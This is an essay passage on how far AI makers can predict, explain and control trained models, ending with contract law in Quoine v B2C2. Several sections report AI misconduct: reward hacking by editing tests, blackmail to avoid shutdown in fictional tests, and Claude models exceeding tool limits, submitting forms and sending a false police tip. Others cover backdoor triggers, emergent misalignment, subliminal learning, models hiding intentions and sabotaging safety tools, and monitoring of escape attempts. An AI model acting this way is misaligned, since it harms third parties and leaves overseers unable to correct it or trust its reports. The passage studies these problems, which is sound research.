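Developers are in a similar position with single answers. They can predict many of them, such as the capital of France, and they can estimate how often the model will go wrong, like the company with the medical chatbot. They can also run the model on a question before any customer asks it, though only if they think of the question. Strictly, this produces the answer early rather than predicting it. It may still matter for blame, since a company that could easily have tested a dangerous question has a weak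 excuse for not knowing the answer.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers argue that predicting what programs do is impossible in principle. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) cites Rice's theorem, published in 1953. According to the theorem, no general method can decide whether a program has a behaviour that some programs have and others don't, such as producing a specific output.

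The proof for a simple case takes four steps:

1. Suppose that a checking program could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints "boo".
2. Take any program P, and write a new program that first runs P with its printing switched off and then prints "boo".
3. The new program prints "boo" if and only if P eventually stops.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program ever stops, which Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

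This rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it may still be possible to find the right answer for a particular program. For example, anyone who reads the five steps of the cash machine's program can see that it never prints "boo".

The output of a language model is also decidable in principle if its answers have a maximum length. Each token takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a model limited to 1,000 tokens always finishes, and one can find out what it will write by running it. One could in principle check every prompt of up to ten tokens, because their number is finite. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> prompts of exactly ten tokens, so nobody will ever check them all. The obstacle here is the number of prompts, not Rice's theorem. The theorem becomes relevant again if a model can write programs and run them with no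 limit on time or memory.

Programmers can also make some of a system's behaviour easy to predict. If they write a line of code that deletes the word "cyanide" from every answer, they know without running the model that no customer will see that word. The model may still describe the poison in other words, which no such simple line would prevent.

Rice's theorem is also of no help in separating weak AI from strong AI, because it covers hand-written programs as well as trained ones.

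Yampolskiy also cites Stephen Wolfram's claim that one can't predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. But he also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that one can predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these programs by ignoring the small details. Similarly, the medical chatbot's yearly total of harms is much easier to predict than its next answer.

### Whether a less intelligent mind can predict a more intelligent one

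Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has another argument that applies only to machines cleverer than we are. He argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what such a machine will do, even if they know its final goals:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. She could then make the same decisions herself.
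3. She would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof wrongly assumes that only someone clever enough to think of a decision can predict it. People often predict each other from habits, or from information the other person doesn't know they have. For example, a beginner who knows that a certain grandmaster always opens with the king's pawn can predict her first move. Parents who can't do their daughter's physics homework may know exactly when she will give up on it.

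Yampolskiy's conclusion may still be right, because he denies only that anyone can predict all of a system's decisions, and these examples cover a few decisions each. If a chess program plays better than everyone alive, a person without a computer will surely fail to predict some of its moves. But this follows from how hard chess is, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't add much.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict an AI's behavior better than chance. The developers of Deep Blue, and of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, didn't know which move their program would make next, but they could predict that it would try to win. It can be easier to predict the result of a clever agent's actions than the actions themselves, just as a passenger may know that a taxi will reach the airport but not which route it will take.

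He also quotes critics who think people could predict a good deal about a superintelligence. Michael Nielsen points out that the laws of physics would exclude some possibilities. Nick Bostrom suggests that people could predict what a superintelligence would do from its creators' values, because the creators could influence its values. This works only if the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend.

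The argument gives little support to the control criterion in any case. Turing defied anyone to predict the replies of his small program on the Manchester computer, though the program was not cleverer than a person. Yampolskiy quotes the point that a machine less able than a person overall might still be unpredictable, because it searches among options that people find hard to think about. A machine's output can therefore be unpredictable to its maker whether the machine is cleverer than she is, less clever, or not clever at all.

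### Tracing how a model reached its answer

When makers explain an output, they already know what it was, unlike when they predict it. They can also run the model again with one thing changed. If Lucie's bank wants to know whether her rent affected her credit score, it can enter a lower rent and see whether SmartCredit gives her more than 550.

With a chatbot, this kind of test can go wrong because output varies between runs. If an investigator deletes a sentence from a prompt and gets a different answer, the cause could be the deletion, or the server could have been busier the second time. To be sure, she has to repeat both versions many times or use the slower arithmetic that always gives the same result. Making a model's output reproducible therefore also makes it easier to explain.

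Such tests show which parts of the input mattered but not what the model did with them. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which it used to find out how Claude adds 36 and 59. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, tend to correspond to things people can recognise, such as a word or a place.
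2. They give the model a prompt and record which features become active.
3. They draw a diagram of how the active features affect one another and the next word.
4. They test the diagram by suppressing or adding a feature in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the diagram implies.

For example, when the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas become active and lead to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

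In the best-known result, Claude was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and added a line about hunger ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it had written the first word of the new line, although the researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed these features, Claude wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

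The makers therefore learned by experiment that they had been wrong about how their own model wrote verse. The result also counts against Yampolskiy's assumption about prediction. A researcher who saw the "rabbit" features could have predicted the last word of the line before the model had written any of it, even if she was bad at rhyming.

But Anthropic reported that the method gave a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even on short, simple prompts it captured only a fraction of the model's calculations, and it could take a person several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. The successes may also be unrepresentative, because researchers tend to publish their clearest examples.

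Asking the model to explain itself is much quicker but less reliable. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the two numbers, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which wasn't the method they had found inside it. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and had learned to add separately.

Since then, developers have relied heavily on another source of explanations, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This text can show where a model misread a question or which shortcut it considered, but it may leave out some of what led to the answer. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledged in December 2026 that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it out. He also said that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning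 contained when asked to.

OpenAI expects current ways of auditing models to get worse as loss falls, and proposes that companies stay within certain limits until they have, for example, a successor to monitoring written reasoning. Makers may therefore lose some of their ability to explain particular answers unless methods that look inside the network improve quickly enough to compensate. Kaplan is more hopeful about detecting specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with a test, which is a narrower task because it doesn't require a full explanation of the misconduct. He thinks companies can still do this if they strengthen their monitoring models along with the models they monitor.

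### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Nobody knows how to solve open problems in mathematics, so they are a good test of whether her description also fits trained models.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an internal model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of these 372 problems and solved another 27% in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed.

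The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also lists a solution to an operator algebra problem that had been open since the 1940s.

People gave the model very little guidance. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Most followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. The exceptions include a result about the Riemann zeta function, where a person edited the write-up to make it easier to read. Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten of the proofs in the release,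 while International Business Times cites a report that OpenAI published none.

By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Nobody at OpenAI had written an instruction containing the wrong sign, whereas Lovelace had expected any mistakes to come from wrong instructions on the punched cards.

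OpenAI's staff designed the network and its training, chose the problems, set the procedure and the amount of computing, and decided which results to publish. They didn't specify the steps of the proofs, and they couldn't have, because the problems were open and they didn't know how to solve them. Lovelace's astronomers, by contrast, knew the method for calculating the moon's motion, though not the results, and someone could have punched that method onto cards.

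A follower of Lovelace might answer that people do know how to order a proof, because they can type in the problem and ask for one. Her statement remains true in this sense, but it has become much weaker. The same kind of order led to a full solution that OpenAI published for about one problem in seventeen, and the staff could not tell from the procedure beforehand which problems those would be. They obtained those solutions, but it would be odd to say that they had known how to obtain them.

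She might answer instead that OpenAI knew how to order the model to learn mathematics. This reply is stronger, because the training procedure certainly was OpenAI's, and Samuel could have said the same of his checkers program. But Samuel set out to build a program that would play checkers well, and he chose the features it considered. OpenAI trained models to predict text and then rewarded them for solving problems, and according to Pachocki, it wasn't clear beforehand that groundbreaking mathematics would appear when it did. The company knew how to order the training, but it found out afterwards what the training had produced.

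Leech and colleagues report that most of the 372 results were general proofs. Only 78 were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying case after case until a general claim fails. This also counts against the suspicion that the model only did a great deal of routine calculation, which Lovelace would have expected of a machine.

None of this proves that the model originated the results in the full sense Lovelace may have meant, since some of the ideas in its proofs may come from mathematicians whose work it learned from.

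A correct proof explains why a theorem is true, but not how the model came to write that proof rather than another or none. A mathematician can understand the proof completely without knowing anything about the model. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, and Leech and colleagues object to the company calling them "reasoning traces". Even a full transcript of the model's written reasoning would leave out its internal computation. The makers could therefore understand a proof and still be unable to explain how their model found it, which is the explanation the Lovelace Test requires.

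## How far makers can shape and correct what a trained model does

The makers of a trained model often can't predict or fully explain its answers, but they may still be able to steer it. How well they can depends on what they are trying to achieve and how quickly they notice when something goes wrong.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An outcome that was certain to happen anyway doesn't count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Success by luck doesn't count either, so someone who wins a fair lottery didn't control the result.

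On their account, control has four requirements. They illustrate several of them with an office that someone wants to keep within two degrees of 20°C.

1. **Goals:** someone has to choose the temperature and be able to change it later.
2. **A control loop:** the thermostat measures the temperature, decides whether the room needs heat, switches the heating on or off, and measures again.
3. **Requisite variety:** the system must have enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. The heating has to cope with a blizzard, and a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless however powerful the heating was. The term comes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby.
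4. **Aligned subsystems:** the parts must not work against each other, as they would if someone set the air conditioning to 16°C.

Makers can shape and correct a system without predicting each thing it does. Someone who installs a thermostat can't say when the heating will come on next February, because she doesn't know what the weather will be. She can still be confident that the room will be warm, because the thermostat turns the heating on whenever the temperature drops too low. Similarly, a delivery company can get parcels to their destinations without deciding how its drivers handle the trucks.

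Chin and colleagues add that one can control a goal without controlling the smaller goals that serve it. A company might therefore control whether its chatbot is usually polite, but not the wording of any particular reply. Dennett's requirement is stronger, since his controller must be able to drive a thing into whichever of its normal states she wants.

The definition lets whoever sets a goal decide what counts as achieving it "reliably". Suppose that a chatbot should tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance, but fails to do so in one of every 200 such conversations. Under the definition, its maker is in control if she was aiming for 99% reliability, but not if she was aiming for 99.9%. A company could therefore gain control, on paper, by lowering its standards without changing the chatbot. Saying that a maker controls a model means little unless she also states the goal and how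 often the model may miss it.

Chin and colleagues also argue that nobody has absolute control, because no system can counteract every possible disturbance. If the control criterion required absolute control, even a cash machine would be strong AI, since its bank can't rule out every fault.

### Written norms and how training uses them

Some makers now publish the goals they set for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Anthropic treats it as the final authority, so other guidance and training should agree with it. The company wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and several Claude models contributed to it. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. It covers the general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it.

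OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a chain of command to determine whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. In an article about the document, OpenAI explains that the aims in the opening section aren't instructions to the model. Benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about a delivery company, whose drivers can do their jobs well without caring whether it gains customers, because their goals need to agree with the company's only where the two overlap.

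Such documents look like specification, since people write them and they describe what the output should be like. But they don't work like the cash machine's five steps. The cash machine refuses a wrong code because step 4 is part of the program that it runs. A constitution affects a model mostly through training, which shifts the weights towards answers that fit it. Anthropic published an early version of the method in 2022:

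1. The model answers a difficult request.
2. Researchers prompt it to criticise its answer in the light of a written principle, and to rewrite it.
3. They train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better.
5. Further training rewards the kinds of answer that win these comparisons.

People wrote the principles, but models wrote the improved answers and made the comparisons, so what the principles mean in practice depends partly on how a model interprets them.

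*Claude's new constitution* (2026), which introduced Anthropic's current approach in January, warned that training is difficult and that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI likewise wrote in October 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

Makers can also steer a finished model by adding text, called a system prompt, to what it receives. A bank that offers a chatbot might put the instruction "Discuss only our mortgages" in front of every conversation. Adding a system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it changes the probability of each next token, as any earlier text does. It is much quicker than retraining, which makes it useful for correcting a fault, but it can introduce one just as quickly.

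### How often current models cheat

The AI safety company Gray Swan has measured reward hacking, a kind of misconduct in which a model gets credit for a task without really doing it. For example, a model asked to repair a program might instead change the test that checks it. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. Several models from other companies, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, had rates of 10% or more.

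All these companies build broadly similar networks, so the spread suggests that a maker's choices have a large effect on how often a model cheats. But Gray Swan thinks the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. Suppose an agent meets 20 of them, each independent of the others. With a rate of 0.8%, the chance that it cheats at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.008)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 15%.

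At a rate of 4.1%, it is about 57%. A company running 10,000 agents at the lower rate should expect about 1,600 acts of cheating a day. It might reasonably say that it controls how honest its agents are in general, but it could hardly claim to control their honesty on every task.

Cheating is also only one of many things the constitution and the Model Spec cover, and a model can do well on one while doing badly on another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. The Claude 4 models were the first that Anthropic assessed for such problems during training, and blackmail was one of several it found. Testing during training improves the control loop because a maker who finds a problem can still change the rest of the training.

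### Emergent misalignment

A maker may teach a model what she wants and change something else at the same time. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short examples. In each one, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples were about ethics or politics.

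The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave what they called misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included statements that AI should enslave people and dangerous suggestions for a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect was weaker in an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but in later work the rate reached about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

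One comparison suggests why this happened. The researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy didn't become misaligned. So the flawed code alone wasn't enough, and what it implied about the assistant seems to have mattered. Someone who secretly gives people dangerous code is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, and a model that has learned from human writing may connect the two.

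In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present, and almost never without it. A maker who didn't know the phrase could have tested this model thoroughly and concluded that nothing was wrong.

Other training data can produce the same effect as insecure code. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even a model with half a billion weights was affected.

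In these experiments people deliberately chose bad examples, which a careful company would try not to do. A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 describes something closer to an accident. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it in real environments that the company had used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat because cheating earned rewards, and other bad behaviour developed alongside the cheating. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of these things.

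These results fit badly with Samuel's view that a machine's apparent intentions all come from its programmer. Samuel could still call the model's hostility a subsidiary intention, since the researchers designed the training procedure in Betley's experiment. But praising dictators doesn't help a model to write insecure code, whereas a preference for the centre of the board helps a program to win at checkers.

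### Subliminal learning

Makers can't always avoid such surprises by reading the training data, as Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

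The same thing happened with worse traits. When the numbers came from a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, the copy gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

An invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this is possible. Both weights start at 1. The next number the model writes is *a* + *b*, and its fondness for owls is *b*. Someone raises *b* to 3, which makes the model three times as fond of owls and changes the number it writes from 2 to 4. She then trains a copy of the original model to write 4. Each weight has the same effect on the number, so training raises both equally, to 2. The copy now writes 4 and is twice as fond of owls as before, although its training data contained only a number.

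Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Suppose two models start from the same weights and the first changes slightly. A small enough step of training the second to imitate the first can't move it further from the first, whatever the training text. In their experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the models started from different weights, which makes sense if a different model's preference for owls depends on weights that have little to do with numbers.

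This matters in practice because companies often train models on text that other models wrote. A maker could choose every line of such data and still not know what she was teaching. But subliminal learning mainly makes the effects of training harder to predict. She can still ask the model about its favourite animal before and after training, and use different data if the answer changes.

### Finding and reversing unwanted traits

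A 2025 method called persona vectors lets makers look for some of these changes inside the network. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues tested it on two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights, using traits such as flattery, malice and making things up. To find the vector for flattery, they proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They gave the model instructions to flatter the user, and collected its answers to a set of questions.
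2. They did the same with instructions not to flatter.
3. They recorded the numbers that the network computed while producing each answer, and averaged them for each set.
4. They subtracted one average from the other.

If three of these numbers averaged 2, 5 and 1 in the flattering answers and 2, 1 and 1 in the others, that part of the vector would be the difference between them: 0, 4 and 0. Adding the vector to the network's calculations made the model flatter more, and subtracting it made it flatter less.

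The researchers could also use the vectors to see what further training had done. The farther this training moved a model in the direction of a trait's vector, the more of that trait appeared in its answers. They could identify training examples likely to cause problems before training on them.

Subtracting a vector from a finished model reduced the unwanted trait but could make the model worse at other things. Adding the vector during training worked better, and the researchers compared this to a vaccine. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it, and the researchers can remove the vector afterwards.

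There are simpler remedies. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore an emergently misaligned model. In Anthropic's study of cheating, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its other misconduct by 75 to 90%, although it still cheated. As with the security class in Betley's experiment, the same behaviour no longer implied a bad character.

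These results show that makers can correct a model even when they can't explain its individual answers, as circuit tracing tries to do. But most of the remedies work only once someone has thought of the trait. For example, a developer would build a vector for a love of owls only if she already suspected that her model had that trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and proposes a way to measure which training pressures are responsible. If methods like this work well, makers may be able to remove the cause of a trait before it appears.

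### Grok's posts in July 2025

Two incidents show how makers have steered models that were already in contact with the public or its websites. The first involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to people on the social network X. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hatred online.

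According to the account quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the posts to an update late in the evening of 7 July that had unexpectedly brought back old instructions. According to Dataconomy, these included "tell it like it is" and an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering.

People had therefore written the instructions but not the posts. xAI says it hadn't meant to use those instructions again, and it evidently didn't foresee their effect. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, and X deleted some of the posts amid growing outrage. xAI then removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published Grok's new system prompt.

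The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying language model. The prompt probably did make a difference, if the posts stopped once the instructions were removed. But an instruction to match someone's tone doesn't tell a model to write about Hitler. Its effect depends on what users write and on the model's weights, which determine how the model interprets the instruction. Musk said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that some users were steering it more effectively than xAI was. A model trained more strongly against such posts might have responded to the same instructions with, at worst, a rude reply.

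Of Chin and colleagues' four requirements, xAI had a clear goal (it said it wanted Grok to be helpful and truthful) and an effective means of intervening (it could switch the chatbot off). The weak part of its control loop was noticing the problem. xAI could stop further posts within a day, but it couldn't do anything about the ones people had already read.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described a different kind of failure, in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted forms on real websites, obtained restricted data and got around limits on one of their tools during tests and the company's own use. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed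 in July and September.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages and came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It sent the police a tip written as if by someone who recalled seeing a person "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was making up example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

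An omission in the instructions can explain this failure, but not every failure. In another test, the maker had correctly instructed the same model to stop before the final submission. The model still submitted the form several times, because it wrongly predicted that a confirmation page would follow.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, by which it means that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, the company is now fixing or removing environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions, so training probably encouraged the behaviour. Claude's makers wanted it to finish tasks, but much like the imaginary office assistant that cancelled another team's booking, it sometimes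 did so in ways nobody had asked for.

Anthropic had foreseen some of the danger, though it hadn't been looking for a false police tip. It had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk tests. In late August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In September, Anthropic assessed the earlier break-ins and found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to do harm while narrowly pursuing a task.

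Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police as calling the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, Anthropic could stop at any moment, but that was of little use until it knew there was something to stop. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials responded by requiring AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents.

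The company then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also extended its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. In tests, its new detection tools blocked all the reported cases. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. It is harder to show that the tools have enough of what Ashby called variety to deal with unanticipated behaviour from Claude.

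Cutting off the internet avoids this difficulty, because a model with no connection can't send anyone a false tip, whatever its weights incline it to do. But it also limits what the model can do. Chin and colleagues describe this as a common trade-off, in which keeping a subsystem in line with one's goals reduces its capacity to deal with the unexpected. A company can accept that limitation more easily in its own tests than in a product people buy to search the web, and Anthropic announced no change to web access for its customers.

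## How courts and lawmakers have used control of output

Courts and lawmakers have to settle specific questions, such as whether a contract is valid, who pays for an injury or who owns a picture. They rarely need to decide whether a system is weak or strong AI to do so. They have used different senses of control for different questions, so they can attribute a system's output to its maker for one purpose but not for another.

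### The mispriced trades in Quoine v B2C2

A cryptocurrency dispute in Singapore produced one of the most detailed judicial discussions of programmers and their programs. Quoine ran an exchange where people could swap one cryptocurrency for another. B2C2 traded there using software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely himself. On 19 April 2017, that software sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades with two other customers. At the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin per ether, B2C2 would have received about 12 bitcoin.

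The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) traces the trades to a chain of events:

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own buy and sell orders. The program could no longer see prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders.
2. Quoine's own orders had kept the market going, and as they ran out, few orders of any kind remained.
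3. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software used the remaining orders to value their positions, concluded that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
4. B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. When it found too few, it fell back on a price that Boonen had typed in beforehand, 10 bitcoin per ether.
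5. The exchange matched the forced purchases with B2C2's offers.

Boonen had included the fallback price because his software couldn't run without a price to start from. He had first set it very high, then at 50 and finally at 10. When Quoine's staff saw the trades the next day, they cancelled them and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's conditions that made filled orders irreversible.

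### Why the judges examined the programmer's mind

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which allows a court to refuse to enforce a contract if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. In an earlier Singapore case, a seller accidentally advertised a $3,854 printer for $66 and didn't have to honour orders from buyers who had realised the price was a mistake.

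In Quoine's case, nobody knew about the trades until they had happened. The trial judge decided in 2019 that because the programs were deterministic, the court should consider what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the relevant part. The judge contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender. To find out why a blender was run, one asks the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. But the person who switches on trading software doesn't determine how it works, so he thought one should ask the programmer.

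Four of the five appeal judges agreed. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept an offer at 10 bitcoin, and whether he was trying to profit from such mistakes. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. Otherwise a programmer could discover that customers were making a mistake, leave the program running to exploit them, and escape the consequences because he had been innocent when he wrote it.

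Boonen knew far less than this. He had thought a sale at the fallback price unlikely and hadn't considered in detail how one might happen. The majority wrote that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know of the customers' mistake in advance. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by cancelling the trades, although B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

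Two critics of the trial decision had objected that nobody can expect a programmer to know about a future mistake. The majority answered that the programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake. The company with the medical chatbot had foreseen the type.

The appeal judges also thought that the customers hadn't been mistaken about the price. They had wrongly believed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of their contracts with B2C2. This alone might have defeated the defence, at least under the ordinary common-law rule, so the judges assumed there had been a relevant mistake when they discussed Boonen's knowledge.

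Boonen had specified the fallback price but predicted neither the trades nor the events that led to them. The judges looked at his state of mind because he had written the rules. His company, B2C2, won because he hadn't foreseen the mistake, and it might have lost the money if he had.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine undo the trades. B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", and Mance took this as proof that B2C2 had recognised the error as soon as anyone there saw the trades. He proposed asking what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that it was unconscionable to keep such a windfall.

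Mance argued that the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because Quoine would have to show either that Boonen had foreseen these particular trades or that he had believed every possible sale at his fallback price would be a mistake. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them haven't agreed to accept whatever an obvious malfunction produces. He added that a breakdown need not be anyone's fault. For example, a mouse might have eaten through the cable that brought Quoine its prices.

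The majority considered this approach artificial because it replaced the actual trading with an imagined meeting on a trading floor. The parties had chosen a method in which nobody would know the terms in advance, and they hadn't reserved a right to check the result. Quoine didn't give itself a right to reverse abnormal trades until September 2017, five months after the disputed trades.

The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, which matters when a program may resell what it buys within minutes. Before Quoine reversed the payments, B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance replied that a court could refuse to undo a trade if doing so would hurt an innocent buyer, and nobody had argued that these sales prevented the court from undoing the trades. His approach seems fairer in this case, though it leaves traders less sure which trades a court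 will undo.

### What the judges left open

The majority defined a deterministic program as one that always produces the same output from the same input. "To put it another way", they continued, B2C2's software would do just what Boonen had programmed it to do and couldn't develop its own responses to changing conditions. They thus treated output determined by the input as the same thing as output specified by the programmer.

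| Program | Does the same input always give the same output? | Did a person write the rules for its responses? |
|---|---|---|
| B2C2's trading software | Yes | Yes |
| A hand-written program that adds a random amount to each price | No | Yes |
| A trained model with sampling off and arithmetic in a fixed order | Yes | No |

The difference didn't matter for B2C2's software. But if a court applied only the first half of the definition to a trained model, it might treat the model as deterministic and examine the state of mind of engineers who had never thought about the price of ether. A court would still have reason to ask what a programmer intended when a hand-written program adds a random amount. The majority's reasoning depends on specification, because Boonen's state of mind was relevant only if he had decided how the software would respond.

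The trial judge expected the law to develop further, especially for AI that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines the unanswered question of whose mental state counts when a company makes a contract through a non-deterministic AI with no person involved at the time.

Suppose a supplier means to offer coats at $50 each but types $0.50, and a shop's buying agent, which runs on a language model, orders 1,000 of them. The shop's owner is asleep, and the engineers who trained the model have never heard of the shop. The model's written reasoning includes a statement that the price must be an error. It would be odd if the shop could keep the coats for $500 because no human knew about the error.

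A court could treat the model's note as the shop's knowledge. It could also consider what the owner had told the agent to do, since the majority in Singapore referred to "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer. An instruction to look for pricing errors would count against her. Or the court could follow Mance and ask what a reasonable buyer would have realised. That test would be the easiest to apply to a trained model, because the court would not have to find a programmer who planned the response or decide whether the model knows anything.

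*Contract Law and Technological Disruption* (Brownsword and DiMatteo, 2025) contains an extended critique of the case. The critique's central point is that one or both parties decided to rely on technology. This fits the shop's owner, who didn't control what the agent wrote but chose to let it buy coats for her.

### How EU law separates AI from other software

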